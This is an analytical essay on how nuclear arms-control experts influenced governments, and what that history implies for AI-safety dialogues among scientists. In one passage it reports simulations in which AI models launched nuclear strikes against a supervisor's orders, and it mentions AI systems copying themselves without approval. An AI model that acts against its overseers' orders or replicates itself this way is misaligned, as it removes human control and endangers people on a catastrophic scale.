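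In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. On the same day they signed an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers. Moscow therefore got the link between offence and defence that Kosygin had demanded and McNamara had offered. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, so the institutions that had retained the idea did not keep it permanently.

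American experts made the argument first and the Soviet position changed later, which fits Adler's explanation. But this sequence cannot show how much the private meetings contributed. Adler himself lists other reasons for the Soviet change, including the American lead in technology, the wish to make parity with the United States permanent and the hope of saving money.

An earlier proposal shows that experts could persuade the American government without the Soviet government accepting their idea. In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic weapons production under an international authority if other countries accepted the same control. This offer, the Baruch Plan, drew on a report that scientists had helped to write. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because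 it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

Adler's theory leaves room for such failures. In their conclusion to the special issue, Adler and Haas (1992) suggest that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create. The conclusion later appeared in Spanish as *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*.

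### How like-minded the arms controllers were

Adler's account gives defenders of the AI dialogues less support on like-mindedness. He found that the arms-control community was a collection of factions that shared common ground against various rivals. Some of its scientists favoured disarmament and supported arms control as a temporary measure, while strategists like Schelling mainly wanted a more stable balance between the two arsenals. A later essay, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), finds a similar mixture among supporters of the ABM Treaty, who variously wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over Moscow.

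The arms controllers' rivals held more extreme positions in both directions. One group thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war if it aimed at enemy forces and built defences. Others wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or hand them to a world government. Even this second group overlapped with the arms controllers, and SANE, the best-known American peace group, sometimes helped them.

The founders of the field did not even agree about missile defence. Brennan, who had edited one of the three books, argued for it in 1969, and so did Wohlstetter, whose studies of vulnerability had supplied much of the theory. In a 1964 article, Wiesner and York doubted that technology could solve the problem of national security. Paul Nitze, a defence official who later helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty, called the article "outrageous".

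By the end of the decade, opinion among scientists was more uniform. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence opposed it. He was on the losing side of that debate and may have exaggerated. If he was roughly right, the experts gained influence in Congress even though they nearly all agreed, which gives some support to the arms-control reply.

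The IDAIS scientists share a fear of losing control of AI, which makes them a narrower group than the one Adler describes. His history seems to favour a broader alliance. An official who worries only about terrorists could support a red line against AI systems that help build biological weapons, even if she thinks loss of control is fanciful. The arms controllers gained allies of this kind because people could accept limits on missile defence for different reasons, without first agreeing on whether the world should eventually get rid of nuclear weapons.

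A linkpost on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, describes Adler's experts as similar in many ways to the effective altruists, a movement that has put much money and many people into AI safety. The post concludes from Adler's work that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions by acting strategically. That is a fair reading of his main claim, but it omits the weapons scientists with White House access and the internal disputes.

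### AI researchers who use the precedent

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear history, one of which is that organised communities of experts can "effectively catalyze arms control". Maas based this lesson on Adler's work, so his article applies the nuclear case to AI but is not independent evidence that the mechanism works. "Catalyze" also implies only that experts can speed up agreement between governments that already have some reason of their own to agree. Defenders of the AI dialogues need a stronger claim if they want to show that experts can change what a state wants.

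Maas wrote about military AI, where a government usually owns the system or can order changes to it. The IDAIS scientists are mostly concerned with general-purpose systems that private companies develop. Maas also expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce even when nobody does anything unusual. He concludes that assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. If so, experts might persuade two governments to promise human control over their weapons and still not prevent the accidents they fear.

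Many critics doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide, because AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private developers play a large part and people disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts, helps people avoid policies that would not work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying the precedent, but it does not show that AI experts will repeat the arms controllers' success, and Hatz does not claim that it does.

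Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the most recent appeal to the precedent in a June position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They write from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but do not speak for it. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks but is unprepared for military AI, so AI researchers must take a leading role in developing it. They cite Pugwash as an example of scientists doing their part. They take the idea of expert communities from Adler, and want these to include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders as well as scientists. Such communities would be closer to the mixed coalition of the 1960s than most AI safety dialogues are. More speculatively, they suggest that AI systems themselves could take part.

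Their case for putting researchers in the lead is mainly technical. Arms control agreements have relied on physical measurements that both sides could check. Under a later treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. No comparable test can show that an AI model will not recommend a nuclear strike. Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations in which models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and others in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. They argue that an agreement would be worth little if neither government could tell whether its own system would comply with it.

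This is a good argument that AI researchers have work to do, but it leaves open whether governments would use the results. Fujimoto and Benz concede that they may be wrong in their core assumption that arms control has succeeded and will continue to, and that it may be too early for AI arms control. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. They also describe a discouraging precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. This is partly because biological research has so many civilian uses and so many private companies and laboratories do it. AI resembles biology in both respects, whereas the ABM Treaty restricted large radars and launch sites that satellites could photograph.

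## Soviet scientists and Gorbachev's test moratorium

The satellites capable of monitoring compliance with the ABM Treaty could not detect a small nuclear explosion deep underground. Partly for this reason, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet tests everywhere except underground. Opponents of a complete ban kept arguing that Moscow could cheat. Soviet scientists responded in 1986 by letting a private American group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site.

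This case shows more clearly than the ABM Treaty how an expert can influence a leader, because we can trace the physicist Evgeny Velikhov's path from meetings with Americans to Mikhail Gorbachev's office. But most of the evidence comes from participants, who may overrate their own importance. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (July 2026), the latest account, is by three of them, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran. It dates the workshop that launched the project to May 1986 in one passage and May 1985 in another. The earlier date must be a mistake, because the workshop dealt with a Soviet testing halt that began only in August 1985.

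### Velikhov's route to the Soviet leadership

Velikhov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had developed powerful lasers, so the leadership asked him to help review proposals for missile defence. Around 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomey took a plan for interceptors in orbit directly to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. According to Velikhov in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), a commission under a deputy defence minister rejected the plan after a heated debate. In a 1997 interview with the Canadian peace researcher Metta Spencer, he said that he and his colleagues had "found all the holes in it" (*Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*).

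In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences in space that critics called Star Wars. The Soviet academy discussed it within a month. Velikhov thought the dispute over Chelomey's plan had worked like a vaccination, because Soviet scientists already knew the objections. At the end of 1983 the defence minister asked him to chair a group to report on such weapons. Velikhov therefore had access as an adviser more than a year before Gorbachev took power. He also told Spencer that he had helped persuade the military to stop testing anti-satellite weapons, which Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, announced in August 1983.

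After Reagan's speech, Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. American physicists had argued against missile defences in the 1960s, and Soviet scientists now wrote to ask whether they had changed their minds. Only the Federation of American Scientists, a small group focused on arms control and chaired by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, replied directly. It said its position had not changed, and in November 1983 its leaders went to Moscow for talks.

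The two groups were at least as like-minded as the scientists at an IDAIS meeting. Velikhov's committee also talked to supporters of SDI, including the physicist Edward Teller, but von Hippel concedes in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that it had almost no direct effect on the American debate. He thinks it had more effect in Moscow. The committee worked out how cheap countermeasures could defeat a space-based defence, which helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a Soviet equivalent.

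In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee asked Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, then one of its younger members, on a trip to Britain. Velikhov became a close adviser after they returned, and Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. The American visitors did not know about this relationship. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel recalls in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). A critic who examined the guest list in 1983 could reasonably have concluded that the talks would go nowhere. Defenders of the AI dialogues can take some comfort from this, though the same would be true of many meetings that never had any influence.

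### The moratorium and the invitation to American seismologists

Gorbachev announced on 30 July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. Its spokesmen said that the Soviets had just finished deploying a new generation of warheads, while America still had to test its own, and that nobody could verify a moratorium (von Hippel 2013, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*). Officials also hinted that Moscow might be carrying out small tests in secret. Gorbachev nevertheless extended the moratorium several times, until February 1987.

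It is unclear how much the scientists contributed to the moratorium itself. Von Hippel suspects that Gorbachev had in mind Nikita Khrushchev's 1958 moratorium, which President Eisenhower joined. Abrams (2001) attributes Gorbachev's moratorium at least partly to scientists and other private groups, in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's history of these networks. The evidence for the scientists' part in the attempt to verify the moratorium is much better.

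That attempt began in the autumn of 1985 at a conference in Copenhagen, where Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation might check that the Soviet Union was not testing. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar idea. He drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev and showed them to a Soviet diplomat, who insisted that they also call on Reagan to join the moratorium. Cochran recalls in his *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) that this "scuttled the idea". The Federation of American Scientists then invited Cochran to a meeting in Virginia in March 1986, where members of Velikhov's committee responded well.

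In April, von Hippel went to Moscow with Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators who wanted the moratorium to continue. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave them tea and cookies and exchanged polite statements with them. Von Hippel could not tell whether the meeting had accomplished anything, so he suggested that they see Velikhov, who immediately asked if they had any good ideas. They agreed to hold a workshop the following month. As they drove away, one of the legislators told von Hippel, "You scientists can talk to each other!"

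Three groups brought proposals to the workshop in May 1986. The Parliamentarians could monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it. A second plan came from a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, a government agency that needed the Reagan administration's permission. The NRDC's plan required neither US participation nor government permission, so Velikhov signed an agreement with its chairman, the New York lawyer Adrian DeWind, to set up stations around the main test sites of both countries, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Nevada Test Site. DeWind and Cochran had briefed the State Department before they left, and a senior official had replied with a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed their plan. Back in New York, they described the agreement to a meeting of charitable foundations, and Cochran says that three of the foundations gave them $500,000 each.

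Velikhov wanted the Americans back in about a month. When they reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment, they learned they did not have permission to go to the test site. Cochran and a Soviet academician then drafted a memorandum stating that the research did not require recording weapons tests. This persuaded the officials to let the team travel to a place about 180 kilometres from the site, and the team arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

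The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, had still not approved the project. Velikhov later told von Hippel that Politburo hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities, and that when Gorbachev suggested after the meeting that they drop the plan, he answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." He gave Spencer a less dramatic version, in which the Politburo asked for more study and Gorbachev told him to "follow the discussion", which he took as freedom to carry on. Earlier, in 1989, while on the Central Committee, he had written only that the Americans began a week before final permission arrived because their hosts were sure of the government's answer. Cochran believes that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

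In all these versions, the work started before the leadership had approved it. Velikhov acted as a policy entrepreneur, a person who uses their time and reputation to promote a proposal inside a political system, and he took a considerable risk that no visiting American could have taken for him. He recalled that the defence ministry considered even 300 kilometres from the test site too close and talked of high treason.

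### What the seismometers showed

Seismometers record ground movements from both earthquakes and underground explosions. When Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to negotiate a complete test ban in 1962, they disagreed about how often inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year, and Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. American opponents of a ban also said a cheater could hide a test by setting off the bomb during an earthquake, or in a huge cavern that would muffle the shock. Some claimed that a cavern could reduce the signal by a factor of 300, a figure that von Hippel and colleagues consider exaggerated.

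By the 1980s seismologists could detect an explosion masked by an earthquake by looking at higher frequencies. On 14 September 1979 instruments in Norway recorded a strong earthquake near the Aleutian Islands in the North Pacific. Between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second, the recording shows only the earthquake. Between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles, the earthquake is much fainter and a second, sharp signal appears. It came from an explosion in Kazakhstan with the force of about 500 tons of TNT, a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Von Hippel called this a chemical explosion in 2013, whereas the 2026 account calls it a nuclear test, but the method works the same way for both. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev the recording in July 1986.

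To detect muffled tests, seismologists used more sensitive instruments closer to the test site. The project's permanent seismometers sat in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They showed that seismologists could reliably detect a chemical explosion of only 10 tons from 650 kilometres away in the Soviet Union and 300 in the United States.

If a cavern reduced the signal by a factor of 300, and the signal is roughly proportional to the size of the explosion, a muffled test of 3 kilotons (3,000 tons) would look like an unmuffled explosion of 10 tons, which the stations would still detect. A muffled test of 1 kiloton would look like an explosion of about 3 tons, so a station might have to be closer to detect it. Analysts would also have to distinguish such a small signal from quarry blasting, and a cheater could test somewhere else. The three stations around Semipalatinsk were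 therefore not a complete system for verifying a ban, but they provided data for designing one.

The scientists also used chemical explosions in both countries to compare the rock at the Soviet and American test sites. The hard rock at Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves well. Velikhov compared the Nevada site to a children's sandbox, where a signal weakens about twice as much. A Soviet test could therefore look larger than an American one of the same size. Velikhov told Spencer that this was why Americans had accused Moscow of breaking a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the scientists published their measurements for others to check.

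The first recordings, in July 1986, showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. They were weak evidence that the Soviet Union never cheated, since they covered only a short period and the Soviet hosts knew exactly when the Americans were listening. But test-ban opponents had argued that instruments were not good enough and that the Soviet government would never let enough of them into the country. The measurements weakened the first claim, and the Americans' presence in Kazakhstan did much to refute the second. Von Hippel thought in 1989 that the project had probably affected politics more than the moratorium had, because it showed so vividly that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its territory.

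### Six years in Congress

Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman who supported a test ban, held up the first seismogram in the House of Representatives. A congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop also arranged for the project's members to brief a few moderate Democrats who did not yet support a moratorium. Cochran says in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that the Soviet willingness to allow monitoring changed these Democrats' minds. This was domestic persuasion, in which experts win over officials, legislators or party leaders at home who do not share their view. A joint statement would probably have been less persuasive, because the Democrats could have assumed that Soviet signatories would sign whatever their government wanted.

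In August 1986 the House passed a measure to stop American tests above 1 kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The scientists and a mass movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons had both pressed for this. The movement had brought roughly a million people to Central Park in New York in June 1982, and von Hippel believes it also encouraged Gorbachev to think that negotiations might succeed.

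The Senate did not agree to the measure, and Reagan continued to oppose a test ban. His administration took two years to let Soviet scientists visit the stations around the Nevada site. Gorbachev's moratorium ended in February 1987, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. If the project's purpose was to get both countries to stop testing, it had failed by then.

Congress required a halt in October 1992. Two Democratic senators and a Republican attached the requirement to a bill that funded energy and water projects as well as nuclear weapons work, and President George H. W. Bush chose not to veto it shortly before an election. The law allowed up to 15 more tests by the end of September 1996 to fix safety or reliability problems, and none after that if other countries had stopped. It also required the government to negotiate a treaty banning all tests. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists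 discussed the 15 tests with the Department of Energy and its weapons laboratories, and the energy secretary then concluded that none was necessary. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and two fellow physicists nevertheless say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small secret tests. The physicists say the administrations have offered no evidence about Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence about China.

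It is hard to say how much credit the scientists deserve for this result. By October 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Moscow had carried out its last test two years earlier. Congress might have stopped American tests even if the scientists had never taken seismometers to Kazakhstan. The Semipalatinsk site closed in August 1991 after a campaign by a popular movement in Kazakhstan, and the republic's president gave the movement much of the credit, according to the Wilson Center. The project's clearest contribution was to give supporters in Congress an answer on verification in 1986, which they could still use when the politics became easier.

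### Why the scientists did better under Gorbachev than under Brezhnev

Soviet and American scientists had been meeting for decades without stopping underground tests. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to compare Soviet policy on testing, missile defence and conventional forces under successive leaders. Its chapter on testing under Brezhnev is titled "Nothing More to Talk About". The Pugwash conferences and the Doty group were both active in those years, and by the end of the period Velikhov was advising the government. Yet Brezhnev's government accepted no limit on underground tests beyond the 150-kiloton cap it agreed with Washington in 1974. Scientists with similar foreign contacts achieved much less then than Velikhov's circle did after 1985, so the contacts alone cannot explain the later success.

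Evangelista's explanation starts from a state's domestic structure, meaning how it concentrates or divides power. In *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), he disputes earlier scholars' assumption that a secretive, centralised state would be among the least open to outside influence on security. Few people in such a state can give an expert a hearing, but if the expert reaches the leader and persuades him, few others can block the policy.

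Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a Soviet scientist has a 10% chance of persuading the leader, and that a proposal the leader accepts has a 90% chance of becoming policy. His overall chance is 9%. An American scientist has a 90% chance of finding a sponsor in Congress, but then needs the House, the Senate and the president, each of which has a 50% chance of agreeing. Her overall chance is about 11%, so the two systems are about equally open. If a new Soviet leader is 80% likely to accept the proposal, the Soviet scientist's chance rises to 72%. If the House becomes certain to vote for the American's proposal, her chance only doubles, to about 23%. Test-ban supporters were in roughly this position after August 1986, when they had the House on their side but still needed the Senate and the president.

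Brezhnev and Gorbachev both led a centralised state, so domestic structure alone cannot explain the difference between them. Evangelista's comparison therefore also considers whether there was a window of opportunity. Gorbachev's rise opened a crisis window, a short period after a shock or a change of leader when a government will consider proposals it had ignored. Velikhov seems to have understood this when he told the Americans to come straight back after the workshop. Scholars disagree about why Soviet policy as a whole changed. Snyder (1988) emphasised the military's loss of power in the ruling coalition.

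If Gorbachev really did suggest abandoning the project after the Politburo meeting, Velikhov's decision to let the Americans start early made a difference. The evidence that Gorbachev suggested this is mainly Velikhov's own story, in the version he told von Hippel. A sceptic could say that Gorbachev wanted a test ban anyway and that the scientists only helped him advertise it. Cochran himself says that Velikhov was using the Americans to promote glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. Even if Velikhov's story is right, he helped a sympathetic leader go further than he otherwise would have, which is easier than persuading a hostile one.

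If Evangelista is right, an expert who depends on a centralised state can also lose influence when that state becomes more democratic. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) finds that after 1989 the scientists and their foreign partners were freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting the government to carry them out. Velikhov joined the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, hoping to reform the army, but he told Spencer that his years there were "not very fruitful". He blamed Gorbachev for handing control of the armed forces committee to the party's military department, so his lack of influence may have come from too little democracy rather than too much.

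## What sceptics answer and what the reply requires

Velikhov helped a leader who already wanted a test ban, and sceptics think most expert influence on arms control worked this way. In their view, governments limited weapons when the balance of power, the cost or a leader's own aims made limits attractive, and experts provided respectable justifications for choices that leaders would have made anyway. If they are right, arms controllers' high posts and presidents' use of their arguments are weak evidence that experts changed policy.

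### Power, cost and the presidents' own aims

Sceptics can find plenty of support in the history of the ABM Treaty. In *The Double Game*, James Cameron uses declassified conversations to explain why the United States gave up nuclear superiority and accepted parity. He finds that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with what the public and Congress wanted. According to a summary from the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the three presidents hid their true beliefs "behind a facade of strategic language", and Kennedy and Johnson pushed ahead with missile defence while worrying about political damage at home.

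Nixon's White House wanted an agreement before the 1972 election and cared much less about the details. *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that the White House also hoped for an advantage over Moscow. Neither superpower gave up much that it badly wanted. The United States declared its missile-defence site in North Dakota fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and the army dismantled it within months. By then the Soviet Union had deployed a new heavy missile, the SS-18, so the competition continued in other weapons.

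Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and that limits mostly succeed for weapons of little military value. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear arsenals, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. A sceptic could conclude that experts succeed when they ask governments to give up something the governments can do without.

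This argument has a gap. If presidents used strategic language to hide political motives, somebody must have found that language convincing. By 1969 the critics of missile defence had helped to make it controversial in Congress, so even a president who cared only about votes had to take their case into account. Experts can therefore influence a leader without changing his mind. But such influence lasts only as long as the political pressure, and it is less than defenders of the AI dialogues usually hope for.

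Haas called the impact of expert communities "conditioned and bounded" by political realities at home and abroad. He treated Ikenberry's economists, who agreed only on issues outside the main political fights, as a limiting case, whereas sceptics would treat them as typical. Missile defence is a partial counterexample, because experts made progress in 1969 even though it was at the centre of a political fight. But they were opposing an expensive system of doubtful value, which is easier than opposing one that works.

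### Whether Soviet decline explains Gorbachev

Sceptics also attribute the end of the Cold War to pressures on the Soviet state. According to a 2001 review in *America* of Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West*, much of the literature on Gorbachev's foreign policy stresses economic decline and the burden of the arms race. The Soviet economy was falling behind, the East European allies were a growing expense, and nuclear weapons made it too dangerous to seek gains by force. The government therefore had good reason to cut its losses, whoever its scientists had been talking to.

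But economic decline can explain only why Moscow needed a new policy, not why it chose the one Gorbachev pursued. His two predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced a similarly bleak economy, yet under them Moscow walked out of arms talks in 1983 and sped up production of new nuclear weapons. China's leaders also had a failing economic system, and they reformed it while keeping tight political control. Gorbachev could have returned to the limited arms control of the 1970s, which would also have given him some breathing space. Instead he accepted intrusive inspections and made large cuts without waiting for the West.

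Part of the explanation may be that Soviet institutes already had alternatives. Jeff Checkel, a political scientist whose work on the subject includes *Ideas, Institutions, and the Gorbachev Foreign Policy Revolution* (1993), traced several of them to IMEMO, a Moscow institute that studied the world economy and international relations. Its analysts had stopped treating world politics as a struggle between classes. Early forms of these ideas existed in the 1960s, but Soviet institutions kept them from the leadership. They reached Gorbachev through advisers such as Alexander Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov, when Soviet foreign policy was in trouble. This history supports the view that access and timing matter, but it is less useful to organisers of international dialogues because there is little sign that foreign contacts influenced IMEMO's analysts much.

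Foreigners had a clearer influence on Soviet military policy. The Palme Commission, a group of mostly elder statesmen led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, began work in 1980. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought it the idea of "common security", that neither side in a nuclear rivalry can be safe unless the other feels safe too. The Soviet member, Georgi Arbatov, became one of Gorbachev's early foreign policy advisers. Gorbachev made almost the same argument to the party congress in February 1986, and later said the commission's report had influenced him.

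A sceptic can reply that a leader who wanted support in Western Europe would naturally quote West Europeans. Gorbachev seems to have had few firm ideas about foreign policy before he took office, so he probably did learn something. But the same evidence would fit a leader who picked whatever ideas suited his plans at home, and it may be impossible to tell which happened. Common security also did much worse elsewhere. It took about ten years to win general acceptance in West Germany, with help from a mass peace movement, and only a minority in Washington ever accepted it. The idea was the same in all three countries, so domestic politics probably accounts for much of the difference.

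### The failures that a list of successes leaves out

Defenders of the dialogues usually argue from cases in which experts got their way. Haas's special issue is also weighted towards such cases. It covers five expert communities and two similar groups. Haas reports that in the studies of trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer, experts framed the issue early and so helped to bring about the outcomes they preferred.

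Studying only the expert circles that changed a government's policy cannot show whether having members in official posts helped them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten circles succeeded and eight of them had members in such posts. If another 90 circles failed, and 72 of those also had members in official posts, then one in ten circles succeeded both with posts (8 of 80) and without them (2 of 20). If only 32 of the 90 failures had posts, then 8 of 40 circles succeeded with them and 2 of 60 without, which suggests that the posts helped a lot.

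Haas's contributors reduce the problem by comparing countries and periods where experts were active with those where they were not. Evangelista makes a similar comparison between Brezhnev and Gorbachev. Another way to reduce the problem is to study a case where well-placed experts lost.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members who met at the end of October opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb. Six wrote that the United States should never produce it. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor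 Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue. He had asked three officials to advise him, including the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who shared many of the scientists' doubts. By participants' accounts, their meeting with him lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice.

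Few experts have had better access than Oppenheimer's committee, which existed by law to advise on this sort of question. The scientists had a proposal, and the Soviet test had made the government willing to consider new policies, but they failed to persuade their own government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the hydrogen bomb, and so did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence also campaigned for it, so Truman could find distinguished scientists on either side. The Soviet test also helped the bomb's supporters by making a bigger weapon look more urgent, which shows that a crisis can make a government more willing to listen but less interested in restraint.

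The committee also opposed the bomb partly because nobody knew how to make it work. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a practical design, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, persuading Washington to hold back would not have been enough to make Moscow do the same.

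Defeat can harm the experts themselves. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings that dwelt on his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. But Rabi kept his influence, and in 1957 he urged Eisenhower to appoint a full-time science adviser, the post that Wiesner later held under Kennedy. Defenders can therefore argue that the circle recovered within a decade of its defeat in 1949. AI safety experts who expect dangerous systems within a few years may not have that long to recover.

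### Conditions and tests

These cases suggest that like-minded experts need several things to change a state's position. They need authority with people who do not already share their views, because otherwise a leader can choose a rival scientist, as Truman could. At least one of them must be able to advise the people who decide. Opponents at home must change their minds or lose their majority. The experts must have something ready that a government can adopt when it is willing to act, as the American seismologists did in 1986. Finally, an agreement needs the consent of more than one state, so success in one capital may achieve little if another refuses.

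| Condition | What one would observe if it held | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Authority recognised beyond the circle | Experts outside the circle, including critics of its policies, accept its main factual claims | More signatures from people who already agreed |
| Advisory entry | A member holds a post, or meets decision-makers regularly, before they decide | A single briefing or a polite reception |
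| Domestic persuasion | Officials, legislators or party leaders who had opposed or ignored a proposal support it and give the experts' reasons | Praise for the experts without any change in a vote, a budget or a rule |
| A crisis window with a usable proposal ready | After a shock or a change of leader, the government adopts a text or method that the experts had already prepared | A shock followed by new appeals for action |
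| All of this in each state whose consent is needed | Evidence of the first four conditions in every relevant capital | A strong record in one capital and friendly guests from another |

These conditions apply only to the claim that experts made the difference. Governments can reach agreements without meeting them, since two leaders might sign a treaty just to save money or win an election. Even if all the conditions hold, a sceptic can still ask whether the government would have done the same thing without the experts. The best evidence that it would not have done so would be a government adopting an unusual detail of the experts' proposal, or changing its position while its costs and its rivals' strength stayed much the same.

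The proposal also has to be specific enough to work. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas, but only in projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that this wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A red line against AI systems that copy themselves without approval could fail similarly if a developer gave general approval in advance.

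### How the chances combine

Suppose that experts in one country already have recognised authority. They must still gain advisory roles and persuade policymakers at home, and a crisis must create an opening while a proposal is ready. If each of these three events has an independent 50% chance, a number invented for illustration, the probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If an agreement needs two such countries, and events in one don't affect the other, the probability is 12.5% × 12.5%, or less than 2%.

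Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a crisis may both bring experts into government and make their opponents listen. Suppose the window still has a 50% chance of opening, but once it does, experts have an 80% chance of entering government and an 80% chance of persuading their opponents. The chance that all three happen in one country is then 32%.

Countries also affect each other, as Haas notes. In the original example, there is about a 22% chance that exactly one of the two countries changes its position on its own. If the other then follows half the time, the chance that both change rises from 1.6% to 12.5%, the same as the original figure for a single country. If the other follows only one time in ten, the chance that both change is still below 4%.

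The second government's trust in the first therefore matters a great deal. Moscow trusted neither the Baruch Plan nor McNamara's offer at Glassboro, so neither did much to persuade the Soviet government to follow. Some evidence on what makes restraint spread comes from James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre cite. Morrow found that reciprocity was the key to whether countries obeyed the laws of war. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and unilateral restraint was rare. Experts who want one country to follow another would therefore do well to work on verification, since a government that cannot see its rival's restraint has little reason to copy it.

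### How far AI experts agree

The first condition, authority beyond the circle, is the easiest to check now, and the IDAIS scientists meet it only in part. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about it. Many people produce evidence and a few summarise it, but he finds no established process for forming a consensus.

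The closest thing is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Governments commissioned it at the British summit in 2023. The first full edition, published for the Paris summit in February 2025, had 96 expert contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. That is a much broader group than any IDAIS meeting. Bommasani considers it the best summary of evidence available for AI policy. But its main purpose is to summarise, including identifying where scientists already agree, and it has no process for resolving their disagreements. The second edition, published in February 2026, still described expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as divided.

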